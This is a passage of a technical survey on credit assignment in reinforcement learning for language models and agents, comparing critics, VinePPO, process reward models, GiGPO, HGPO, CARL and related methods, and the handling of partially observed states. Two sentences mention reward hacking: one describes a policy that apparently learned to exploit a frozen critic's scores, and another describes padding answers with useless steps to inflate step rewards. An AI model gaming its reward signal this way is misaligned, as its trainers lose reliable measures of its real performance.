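A critic that serves only as a baseline, with $\lambda = 1$, avoids most of this. Its prediction is fixed before the action, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. A bad critic makes updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

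For a language model that writes text without using tools, the assumption holds almost by construction, because the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action adds one token. But two long answers almost never share a state after the first few words, so the critic cannot rely on past results from the same state. It has to generalise from similar texts, which critics often do badly.

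### Ways to score the steps of a language model

Developers have four main ways to obtain step scores when the task itself supplies only a final one.

| Source of the scores | Extra cost | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned critic, as in PPO | A second network, often as large as the policy, to train alongside it | Every token and the final score |
| Repeated continuations, as in VinePPO | Several extra completions from each scored point | A way to restart from that point and to score each completion |
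| Process reward model | Step labels, and a network to train on them | Readable steps with clear boundaries |
| Return decomposition | Usually a network that predicts the final score from part of a run | Complete logs of many runs with their final scores |

### Critics on long texts

The main objection to learned critics is that they are often wrong about long texts. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured this on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. At each step of a solution, they sampled 256 continuations and used the share that reached the right answer as the true value. They counted the critic's prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to only 65% during training. For most of training, its predictions identified the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions.

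Explained variance, a standard measure of critic quality, was high in the same experiments, between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can probably score well on it by separating easy problems from hard ones, without being able to tell a good step from a bad one within a problem.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a more severe failure to two common practices. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length with ordinary PPO, its answers became short and its accuracy fell. One of these practices is starting the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network gives low scores to unfinished text, so the predicted value rises as the answer gets longer, and each token appears to improve the answer. These false gains add up most for the earliest tokens, so the policy learns to prefer those tokens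 and its answers get shorter.

The other habit is to use $\lambda = 0.95$ for the critic's training targets as well as for the policy. In the target for a token 100 tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. For most of a long answer, the critic therefore learns almost entirely from its own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues fixed these problems by training the critic on complete runs before training the policy, and by using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets while keeping a lower value for the policy. On AIME, a competition mathematics exam, with an 8,000-token limit, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO 41.9%. Setting $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well reduced the score to 29.4%, so some bootstrapping was useful once the critic was better trained. With a 16,000-token limit, the repaired PPO beat GRPO on AIME by 48.8%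 to 38.9% but scored slightly lower on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Some of the same researchers then adapted $\lambda$ to the length of the answer in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), setting $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,\ell)$ for an answer of $\ell$ tokens. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, against a reported 50 for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO on the same base model. Without the critic's preliminary training, VAPO scored 11. The critic doesn't account for all of the ten-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and removing that feature alone lowers the score to 54.

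More recent work has extended these repairs to much larger models. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, found that the choice of data for the critic's preliminary training matters. Among answers longer than 24,000 tokens, 5% of those from the untrained policy were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic trained only on the untrained policy's answers has little chance to learn what a correct long answer looks like, so the researchers added answers from stronger policies.

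On a model with 397 billion parameters, Shen and colleagues' method averaged 87.3 across five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern GRPO variant. On a model with 35 billion, it averaged 80.5 across seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4, but in that test the critic also helped choose the training problems. When problems were chosen at random, the method scored 79.0, so about 2.6 points of the 4.1-point gain came from the critic's step scores and the rest of the recipe. Each update took 27% to 40% longer than with GRPO. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat the training runs, and they did not test agents that use tools.

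Other papers change what the critic does. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value, arguing that a network that outputs a number in one pass lacks the capacity for the task. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability of critics to the optimization procedure. In its maths experiments, a frozen critic replaced the answer checker as the only source of reward. Training matched ordinary PPO with answers of up to 5,120 tokens when the critic's predictions were rounded to pass or fail. With continuous scores, performance first rose above PPO's and then fell back, perhaps because the policy had learned to exploit the critic.

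### When a critic is worth its cost

An imperfect critic can still be useful if its errors do less harm than the noise it removes. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that whether a critic helps depends largely on the batch size, the number of episodes used for each update.

Their explanation uses two quantities. The alignment $c$ measures how closely a method's average update points in the direction of the true gradient, with 1 for a perfect match. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much updates from single episodes vary. With $B$ episodes per update, the expected match with the true gradient is roughly

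$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the result above $c$. As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$ because its critic is biased but steady, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 episodes per update, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO scores 0.30. With 10,000 episodes, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO scores 0.95. Their scores are equal at 1,500 episodes.

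The training runs followed this pattern. On maths problems, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 episodes per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. GRPO needed more episodes per update to overtake PPO when tasks were longer. In Pendulum, a simple simulated control task, it overtook a heavily bootstrapped version of PPO with 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200.

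Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns per episode. PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO with 128 or 512 episodes per update. The two methods tied at 2,048 episodes, where GRPO used 18% to 29% less GPU time. PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342.

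These results support using a critic when episodes are long and the trainer can run only a few, but the evidence on agents is limited. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal configuration only once. Their critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the tests that graded the task, and a developer may not have anything comparable for a real booking site.

### Repeated continuations

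VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, does without a critic. The trainer stops at a reasoning step, feeds the text so far back into the model and samples $K$ ways of finishing. The average score of these continuations estimates the value of that point:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that credit. If six of nine continuations succeed before a step and three of nine afterwards, the step gets $-0.33$.

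The estimate is correct on average for any $K$ because it comes from the policy's actual results. But it is noisy, with a standard error of 0.17 for nine continuations and a true success rate of 0.5. VinePPO's estimates still fell within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 65% at best for the critic's. Many of these accurate estimates must come from points where the policy would almost always succeed or almost always fail. When the true rate is 0.5, nine continuations cannot produce an average within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible values are 0.44 and 0.56.

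Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. Sampling the continuations made each iteration up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for one with 1.1 billion. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations to match PPO's best accuracy, so it got there in two-thirds of the time on the larger model and a third of the time on the smaller one. It also beat GRPO with both models on MATH and GSM8K. Since the comparison with PPO changed only the value estimates, it is good evidence that more accurate step credit improves training on maths.

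The solutions in these experiments were short, at most 1,024 tokens. An answer 20 times as long would have many more steps to score, and each continuation could be much longer. The method also requires the trainer to be able to return to an intermediate point. For the booking agent, that would mean restoring the hotel site as well as the text.

### Process reward models

A developer can train a network, called a process reward model, to score steps instead of sampling continuations at every step throughout training. Early process reward models learned from human judgments. For *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people marked individual steps of maths solutions as right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers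 as feedback on steps, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues found that a model trained on step labels was better at choosing among finished solutions than one trained on final answers.

Human labels are expensive, so later developers generated labels automatically. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. OmegaPRM, from the same year, saves computation with a divide-and-conquer search. It tests the middle of a failed solution, then repeats the test in the half that contains the first error, so a 16-step solution takes about four tests.

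Automatic labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a mistaken step, which makes the step look correct, and a weak model may fail after a correct step, which makes it look wrong.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have reduced the need for labels or changed how the scores are combined. SPRO (2025) removes a step from a solution and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the step gets a credit of 0.5. Zhang reports that SPRO's developers found training 3.4 times as efficient with it as with GRPO. But if two steps establish the same fact, removing only one of them changes little, so neither gets much credit.

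PURE (2025) values a point in a solution by the lowest-scoring step still to come, because a policy can inflate a sum of step scores by adding safe but useless steps. AgentPRM (2025) applies TD learning and GAE to the turns of tool-using agents, which makes it very similar to a critic. PRL (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this similarity by showing that, when the objective also rewards varied behaviour, the ideal step reward equals that step's advantage under the best policy.

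These methods weaken the DeepSeek-R1 report's objection that step labels don't scale, but they do less to address its objection that steps are hard to define. A line of algebra is a natural step, but it is less clear where a step ends when a model drafts an itinerary and then starts again.

### Dividing up the return

Return decomposition starts from the final score and divides it among the steps. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network to predict the final return from the run so far. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

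$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

In the failed booking, an accurate predictor would start at 0.75, then drop to 0.6 after the overnight flight and to 0 after the wrong hotel date. The credits for those two steps are −0.15 and −0.6, the same as the advantages calculated earlier. Because the predictor is trained on final returns, the reward doesn't have to propagate back one state at a time as it does in TD learning. The predictor also takes the whole run as input, so it can still use the landing date at step 7.

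The credits always add up to the final prediction minus the first one, but that doesn't show that they are divided correctly among the steps. If a predictor didn't account for the hotel date and its prediction changed only when the itinerary was finished at step 9, the blame would fall on step 9 and the total would be the same. Zhang also treats the scores of critics and process reward models as predictions, unless someone has checked them against real continuations or interventions.

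Several language-model methods build on the same idea. RED (2024) fits a linear regression to the internal activations of an existing reward model to estimate what each token contributed to the score. This requires no extra reinforcement learning, and according to Zhang it improved PPO compared with giving every token equal credit. SPA-RL (2025) trains a small network to estimate progress after each step of an agent's run.

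SCAR (2025) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each segment's credit is its average contribution over all the orders in which the segments could be added. Two segments that contribute equally get equal credit, and one that contributes nothing gets none. This avoids SPRO's problem with duplicated steps. Calculating the credits exactly requires scoring every subset of the segments. The ten-step trip has 1,024 subsets and a 64-turn run has about $2 \times 10^{19}$, so SCAR estimates the credits from a sample.

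## The case for combining episode and step scores

Some researchers argue that neither episode-level nor step-level credit suits every decision. In the booking task, several runs may reach the same hotel form and enter different dates, so the trainer can compare the dates directly. Another run may reach an airline page that no other run visits, so the trainer can score the choices made there only by how the whole run ended. These researchers therefore compare steps wherever the runs provide enough evidence, and their methods need neither a critic nor a process reward model.

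### Two comparisons from one set of runs

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, proposed GiGPO, which adds a step-level comparison to GRPO. A step here is one turn of the agent. For each task, the trainer does the following:

1. Run the agent several times (eight in the experiments) from the same starting point.
2. Give each run an episode advantage $A^E$, as in GRPO.
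3. Find every observation that occurs more than once, whether in different runs or within one run, and collect the actions that the agent took there.
4. Compare the return from each of those steps, $Z_t$, with the average return in its collection:

$$A^S_t = \frac{Z_t - \text{mean}(Z)}{F}$$

5. Add the two advantages, $A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t$, and use the sum to update every token of that turn.

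The divisor $F$ is either the collection's standard deviation or 1. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1 without tuning it.

Their illustration comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. In one run, the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another run, it clicks "next page" on the same results page and never finds the product. With a reward of 1 for success, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $F = 1$, the three clicks get these step advantages:

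- The first item has a return of 0.95 and an advantage of $+0.35$.
- The second item has a return of 0.86 and an advantage of $+0.25$.
- "Next page" has a return of 0 and an advantage of $-0.60$.

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful run the same credit. GiGPO ranks them correctly, but the click on the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Only the discount factor makes their credit differ, so with $\gamma = 1$ it would be equal.

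VinePPO samples new continuations to get its comparisons, whereas GiGPO finds them in runs the trainer already has. GiGPO's extra calculation added about half a second to iterations of about six minutes. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, more than 65% of states recurred. Many of the early repeats came from an untrained agent looping.

If no observation repeats, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. That could happen often on a live booking site, where a changed price or advertisement makes two pages differ. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar pages instead of identical ones, but did not test this.

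The experiments compared GiGPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using the same settings and number of runs for both methods. GiGPO's success rate was 13 to 14 points higher on ALFWorld and 7 to 8 points higher on WebShop. With $F = 1$, the lead on WebShop grew to between 9 and 11 points. Removing either the episode or the step advantage lowered the success rate. PPO with a critic also did worse than GiGPO, but it used the same settings as the other methods, which may not have suited it.

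### One page, two baskets

GiGPO has no value function, but its step comparison still makes the Markov assumption, because it treats two visits to the same page as the same situation. Suppose a shop's checkout page looks identical whether the basket is right or wrong, and the agent can click "buy" or first click "review" to check the basket. Suppose the basket was right for nine of ten "buy" choices but only one of ten "review" choices.

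| Action | Success with a right basket | Success with a wrong basket | Average for the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Review | 100% | 30% | 37% |

Reviewing is better with either basket, but the page average is 45 points higher for buying (82% versus 37%), so the worse action gets the credit. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. More runs would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the reversal.

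The reversal occurs because the agent's choice depends on what is in the basket, which the grouping leaves out. An agent that remembers what it put in the basket will tend to buy when the basket is right and review when it has doubts. If it chose without regard to the basket, and half the baskets were right, buying would average 50% and reviewing 65%, so reviewing would correctly rank higher.

The harm depends on how the trainer uses the page average. GiGPO subtracts it from each run's return as a baseline, which leaves the expected update nearly unchanged. Over many groups, the rare reviews of a right basket and purchases of a wrong one would correct the ranking, but a single group may contain neither. If half the baskets are right and a group has eight visits to the page, in 43% of groups every purchase has a right basket and every review has a wrong one. Updates from those groups usually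 favour buying. The episode advantage doesn't help, because it reflects the same outcomes. A method that replaces each run's return with the average for that action on that page also loses the long-run correction.

### Grouping by history

An obvious remedy is to compare only actions taken on the same page after the same history. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested this with "oracle" groups, whose members share the current state and all earlier states in the agent's memory. GiGPO's step advantages differed noticeably from those of the oracle groups, and GRPO's whole-run advantages differed more.

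However, few steps have such a match. On ALFWorld, about 97% of steps shared their current state with another step. Just over half still had a match when the two preceding states also had to agree, and 19% did when the four preceding states had to. On WebShop, the share fell from about 90% to 40% and then to 9%. The remaining groups were also smaller, which makes their averages noisier. When He and colleagues trained only on steps from oracle groups, training failed.

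The HGPO method therefore combines comparisons at every level. If the agent remembers two earlier steps, each action gets three advantages, one each from groups that match zero, one and two earlier states. The default weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so closer matches count for more.

In the basket example, suppose that the previous page shows which item the agent added and that purchases and reviews are equally common. The average success rate is 0.595 across all visits to the checkout page and 0.91 across visits with the right basket. Buying with the right basket succeeds 90% of the time, so its true advantage is $0.9 - 0.91 = -0.01$. The page-only comparison gives $0.9 - 0.595 = +0.305$. With $F = 1$, HGPO gives $\tfrac{1}{6}(0.305) + \tfrac{5}{6}(-0.01) \approx +0.04$, which removes most of the error. If the agent had added the item five pages earlier, a two-step history would not distinguish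 right baskets from wrong ones, and the error would remain.

He et al. compared HGPO with GiGPO using the same runs and the same agent memory. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, HGPO scored 1.6 to 2.6 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld and about 5 points higher on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.3 to 2.2 points. Lengthening the smaller agent's memory from two steps to four improved GiGPO by 3.1 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop, so memory length mattered at least as much as how the trainer grouped the agent's steps.

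HGPO has no separate episode advantage. Adding one to the smaller model's training lowered success in three of four comparisons, for example from 94.9% to 91.3% on ALFWorld with the longer memory. This conflicts with GiGPO's results, where removing the episode advantage hurt performance. Perhaps an episode score helps most when the step comparisons are poor.

### Forking runs at uncertain decisions

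A trainer can also create matching histories on purpose by returning to one point in a run and trying several actions from it. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) does this only at decisions that seem likely to affect the outcome.

One study began by measuring how many decisions affect the reward. It took 294 states from an agent that answers questions with a search engine, sampled different actions at each, and completed each run with the agent's most likely choices. At more than half of the states, the choice of action made almost no difference to the reward. At about 10%, the reward's standard deviation was above 0.4.

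Testing every state like this would cost too much during training, so CARL uses the agent's uncertainty as a substitute. It samples actions at a state and averages the negative log-probability of their tokens, a quantity called action entropy. In the preliminary experiment, entropy was clearly higher at the states that mattered. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one or more complete runs.
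2. Return to the state with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy, sample another action and finish the run.
3. Repeat until the tree of runs has enough final outcomes, 16 by default.
4. Estimate each state's value as the average value of its branches.
5. Credit each action with the change in value, as VinePPO does, and update the policy only on actions from states with at least two branches.

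Branches from the same state share their whole history, so comparing them never mixes runs that have the right basket with runs that have the wrong one. But, as with VinePPO, the trainer has to be able to return to each fork, which is easy when the agent searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Choosing forks by entropy also misses mistakes the agent makes confidently. If the agent enters the same wrong hotel date in almost every run, CARL is unlikely to fork there.

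Shen, Zhang and colleagues compared CARL with GRPO on seven question-answering benchmarks, scoring the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one (F1). CARL scored 0.7 points higher than GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model limited to ten actions, while generating about as many actions as GRPO in both cases. The gain rose to 1.8 points when the 4-billion-parameter model could take 32 actions, but CARL generated 23% more actions than GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 2.2 points and CARL generated 49% more actions. Except on the smallest model, CARL used far fewer actions in its updates than GRPO did. In the ten-action test, it used 32 per question and GRPO used 81.

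In the same ten-action setting, replacing CARL's step credit with each run's final outcome lowered its score from 58.4 to 52.9, even though the runs still forked at uncertain states. Forking at random states instead lowered the score to 56.2, so the step credit contributed more than the choice of where to fork.

### Trusting step credit only where runs diverge

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated-BEPO*, returned to grouping by observation but limited where the resulting credit applies. Their method merges identical observations from a group of runs into a graph. Each distinct observation is a node, and each recorded action is an edge to whatever the agent observed next. A node's value is the average over its outgoing edges $E(s)$:

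$$V(s) = \frac{1}{|E(s)|}\sum_{(r,s') \in E(s)} \big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The trainer repeats this calculation until the values settle, up to 20 times. It then computes TD errors and combines them with GAE, as in an actor-critic method, but takes the values from the graph instead of a network. When a run passes through a common page, its advantage estimates can therefore reflect the outcomes of all the other runs that visited that page.

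The trainer uses this step credit only at nodes from which the runs continued to at least two different observations. Elsewhere the action gets the ordinary episode advantage. Where the runs do diverge, the formula is

$$A_t = 0.5\,A^E + 1.5\,A^S_t$$

On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, episode credit alone gave 62.5% success. Adding step credit everywhere raised this to 66.4%, restricting step credit to diverging nodes gave 73.8%, and halving the episode credit at those nodes gave 75.9%. A stricter rule that required three different continuations scored 66.8%, because it discarded useful comparisons. Yan and colleagues used a single training seed for these tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

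The rule does not detect hidden differences between visits. The checkout page passes the rule because "buy" and "review" lead to different pages. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with a similar case from ALFWorld, where the agent has to put a mug in a cabinet. The text describes the cabinet but not whether the agent is holding the mug, so the graph merges visits from before and after the agent has fetched the mug.

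They used this kind of ambiguity to compare Gated-BEPO with GraphGPO, another 2026 method, which scores states by their shortest path to success. At the merged cabinet node, runs where the agent is holding the mug succeed as soon as it puts the mug away. Fetching the mug therefore looks like a detour and gets negative credit, even when the agent's hands are empty. GraphGPO almost completely failed to learn from ALFWorld's ordinary observations, but it reached 92.7% when its state description also included details such as the agent's location and what it was holding.

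Gated-BEPO learned from the ordinary observations because it averages over what happened after each visit rather than assuming the best case. When Yan and colleagues replaced the average in the formula above with a maximum, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 90.4% to 65.4%.

Averaging still leaves some error, because a click that adds the right item and one that adds the wrong item may both lead to the same checkout node. That node has only one value, so the two clicks would have the same immediate TD error. GAE passes part of the later outcome back to those clicks, and the episode advantage supplies the rest of the correction.

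### Setting the mixture for each decision

*GACA*, from September 2026, replaces a fixed rule with a weight that varies from step to step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes GiGPO's two advantages and combines them as

$$A_t = (1-w_t)\,A^E + w_t\,A^S_t, \qquad w_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

Here $c_t$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the agent's response, divided by the average for the whole run. A response of average surprise gets a step-credit weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising as average gets only step credit.

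The accompanying tests on ALFWorld give the most direct evidence for combining the two kinds of credit, because they vary only the weight:

| Weight on step credit | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode credit only) | 85.9 |
| 0.25 | 91.2 |
| 0.5 | 93.1 |
| 0.75 | 92.4 |
| 1 (step credit only) | 84.6 |
| Varies with surprise | 96.9 |
| Same weights, shuffled within each run | 88.5 |

Every fixed mixture of episode and step scores beat either score alone by at least 5 points. The further gain from varying the weight is less certain, because the averages cover three evaluations of one trained model and so leave out variation between training runs. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on the same task and model size, GiGPO's success rate had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points between training runs.

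It is also unclear why surprise should be the right signal. GACA's developers compared 32 pairs of decisions, each pair from a single run. When they sampled new responses, the agent varied its action more often at the more surprising decision of each pair, but its choice of action did not clearly matter more to the outcome. CARL's preliminary experiment did find a link between surprise and how much the choice matters, but it used a different agent and sampled several actions per state, while GACA uses one.

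### Gains and matched compute

The table gives success rates on the two tasks used to test most of these methods. Each cell lists the new method's rate first and its baseline's second.

| Comparison | Model size | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Matched compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO and GRPO | 1.5B | 86.7 / 72.8 | 65.0 / 56.8 | Yes |
| GiGPO and GRPO | 7B | 90.8 / 77.6 | 72.8 / 66.1 | Yes |
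| HGPO and GiGPO, four-step memory | 1.5B | 94.9 / 93.3 | 78.1 / 73.2 | Yes |
| HGPO and GiGPO, four-step memory | 7B | 96.0 / 95.6 | 79.3 / 77.8 | Yes |
| Gated-BEPO and HGPO | 1.5B | 93.2 / 90.5 | 74.0 / 70.5 | Yes |
| Gated-BEPO and HGPO | 7B | 94.7 / 91.8 | 77.0 / 72.8 | Yes |
| GACA and HGPO | 1.5B | 96.9 / 94.9 | 81.0 / 78.1 | No |
| GACA and HGPO | 7B | 98.2 / 96.0 | 83.6 / 79.3 | No |

GACA's developers copied their HGPO figures from He and colleagues, who trained for 160 updates. For GACA, they trained the smaller ALFWorld model for 300 updates and reported its best checkpoint. After 150 updates it had reached 92.2%, below HGPO's 94.9%. On WebShop, GACA's agent had a limit of 15 steps per episode, while HGPO's had a limit of 30.

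Results from different papers are not comparable, even when each paper tested its method and baselines under the same conditions. HGPO scored 94.9% on ALFWorld in He and colleagues' experiments but 90.5% in Yan and colleagues'. That difference is larger than the gap between HGPO and Gated-BEPO in the latter experiments. These methods' advantage over GRPO is more consistent. When Yan and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO reached 55.6% on ALFWorld, GiGPO 72.3%, HGPO 76.5% and Gated-BEPO 83.8%.

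## What happens when the agent cannot see the full state

Supporters of episode scores consider them safer than step scores when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Barreto, Augusto and Barbosa give the usual reason in *On the Characteristics of Sequential Decision Problems*. If an action's consequences depend on events missing from the current observation, the action has no single value to learn. Evolutionary algorithms don't need one, because they judge each action as part of a whole run. Barreto and colleagues cite a small task, built by Moriarty and colleagues, in which two different states look the same.

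### Two states that both look blue

The agent starts in a red state or a green state with equal probability and has two actions, L and R. From red, R leads to a blue state. From green, L leads to a different blue state, while R avoids blue and earns a modest payoff. In either blue state, the agent chooses L or R again, and then the run ends. The agent sees only the colour of its current state and has no memory, so it has to follow the same rule in both blue states.

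| Start | L in blue | R in blue | Avoiding blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| Green | −4 | 1 | 0.75 |

Two of these rewards can be worked out from published averages. Moriarty and colleagues report an average value of −0.5 for taking action L in a blue state, so if L gives a reward of 3 in one blue state, it must give −4 in the other. The best memoryless policy earns an average of 1.875, so avoiding blue from the green state must give a reward of 0.75.

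Q-learning keeps one estimate for each action in blue, −0.5 for L and 1 for R, so it chooses R there. Since 1 is more than 0.75, it also enters blue from green, and it earns 1.0 per run. The best memoryless policy avoids blue from green and chooses L in blue, which earns $(3 + 0.75)/2 = 1.875$. In Moriarty and colleagues' tests, a Q-learner settled on the worse policy in every run. With an evolutionary algorithm using 50 policies, about 80% of the population consistently reached the better one.

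### Why Q-learning abandons the better policy

Suppose a Q-learner starts with the better policy. Almost all its visits to blue then come from red, so its estimate for L rises towards 3. Q-learning values the move from green into blue by the best estimate in blue, which is also 3, so entering blue looks much better than 0.75. The agent begins to enter blue from green and gets −4. When it does this in more than 40% of its green starts, the average for L falls below 1 and R looks better. Entering blue still looks worth 1, which is more than 0.75, so the agent never goes back to avoiding it.

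Bootstrapping causes this mistake, since a learner can score individual steps without making it. A Monte Carlo learner also keeps a separate estimate for each action in each colour, but it bases each estimate on the run's actual return. Under the better policy, a run that enters blue from green returns −4. The Monte Carlo learner compares −4 with 0.75 and continues to avoid blue.

### Episode scores can get stuck too

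A correct score for each policy doesn't guarantee that training finds the best one. Suppose the agent always chooses R from red. Let $g$ be the probability that it enters blue from green and $b$ the probability that it chooses L in blue. The expected reward is

$$J(g,b) = 0.5(1 + 2b) + 0.5\big[g(1-5b) + 0.75(1-g)\big]$$

and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial g} = 0.125 - 2.5b, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = 1 - 2.5g$$

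Q-learning finds the policy with $g = 1$ and $b = 0$. The slopes there are $0.125$ and $-1.5$, so gradient ascent would raise $g$ and lower $b$, but both are already at their limits. The policy is therefore a local maximum, with a reward of 1.0. Changing only the choice in green lowers the reward to 0.875, and changing only the choice in blue lowers it to −0.5. The agent has to change both to reach 1.875.

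Whether gradient ascent gets stuck depends on where it starts. From $g = b = 0.5$, the slopes for $g$ and $b$ are $-1.125$ and $-0.25$. The agent quickly learns to avoid blue from green, and once $g$ falls below 0.4, the slope for $b$ turns positive. Training then ends at 1.875. If the trainer adjusts the two probabilities directly in small steps, every start with $g > b + 0.35$, about 21% of the possible starting points, ends at 1.0 instead.

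The evolutionary algorithm had a much easier search. The task has only eight policies that always make the same choice for each colour, so a random initial population of 50 contains about six copies of the best one, and selection only had to keep them. The experiment is good evidence that episode scores rank policies correctly when states look alike, but it provides little evidence about finding a good policy with billions of parameters.

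### What complete returns guarantee

*An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) determines which learners will keep the best policy once they have it. It treats each observation as a player in a game. Each player chooses the action for its own observation, using only the estimated returns of its own actions, and switches if another action has a higher estimate. A policy is stable if no player would switch.

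Let $\pi'$ be a policy that differs from $\pi$ only in its action at observation $s$. With no discounting,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = P(s)\,\big[V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that a run reaches $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average return after the first visit. The equation holds because the switch doesn't affect runs that never reach $s$, and the mix of histories leading up to the first visit is the same under both policies. So a switch that raises the average return at one observation also raises the score of the whole policy. The best policy has no such switch and is therefore stable under Monte Carlo learning.

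This guarantee means that an agent will stay at the best policy once it gets there, but doesn't ensure that it will get there. Pendrith and McGarity show this with a task in which the agent makes two choices in a row and receives a reward only at the end. The agent's second observation is the same whichever first choice it made.

| First choice | Reward if the second choice is 0 | Reward if the second choice is 1 |
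|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best policy chooses 1 both times and earns 2. Choosing 0 both times earns only 1, but this policy is also stable, because changing either choice alone lowers the reward. A Monte Carlo learner can settle on it, as it can in the blue task.

One-step Q-learning cannot even stay at the best policy. Both first choices lead to the same observation with no immediate reward, so Q-learning gives them the same value and ends up making them about equally often. At the second choice, action 0 then averages 0.5 and action 1 averages 0, so the agent switches to action 0. It moves between a policy worth 1 and one worth 0. Methods that count $n$ real steps before relying on a prediction fail in the same way if the task has enough extra steps between the two choices.

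Temporal-difference learning with $\lambda$ below 1 can fail in a milder way. In another of Pendrith and McGarity's tasks, runs start at A or B with equal probability. From A the agent can stop for a sure reward or go on to C, and from B it always goes to C. C pays 1 to runs that began at A and 0 to runs that began at B. Going on from A is therefore worth exactly 1. Without discounting, the learner's estimate is

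$$\lambda \times 1 + (1-\lambda)\,V(C)$$

where $V(C)$ is at most 0.5 because it averages both kinds of run. With $\lambda = 0.95$ the estimate cannot exceed 0.975, so the agent would wrongly take a sure reward of 0.98. With $\lambda = 0$ it would wrongly take anything above 0.5.

Discounting can also break the guarantee, even with complete returns. Suppose half of all runs reach a decision D after one step and the other half after two, and the agent can't tell which kind of run it is in. At D, action 0 gives a reward of 1 in early runs and 1.05 in late ones, while action 1 gives 2 in early runs and 0 in late ones. The average reward at D is 1.025 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, so the learner chooses action 0. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the average reward discounted from the start of the run is about 0.875 for action 0 and 0.9 for action 1. Action 1 is better by this measure because discounting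 from the start gives late runs less weight, while the average at D weights all runs equally.

### Memoryless agents and random choices

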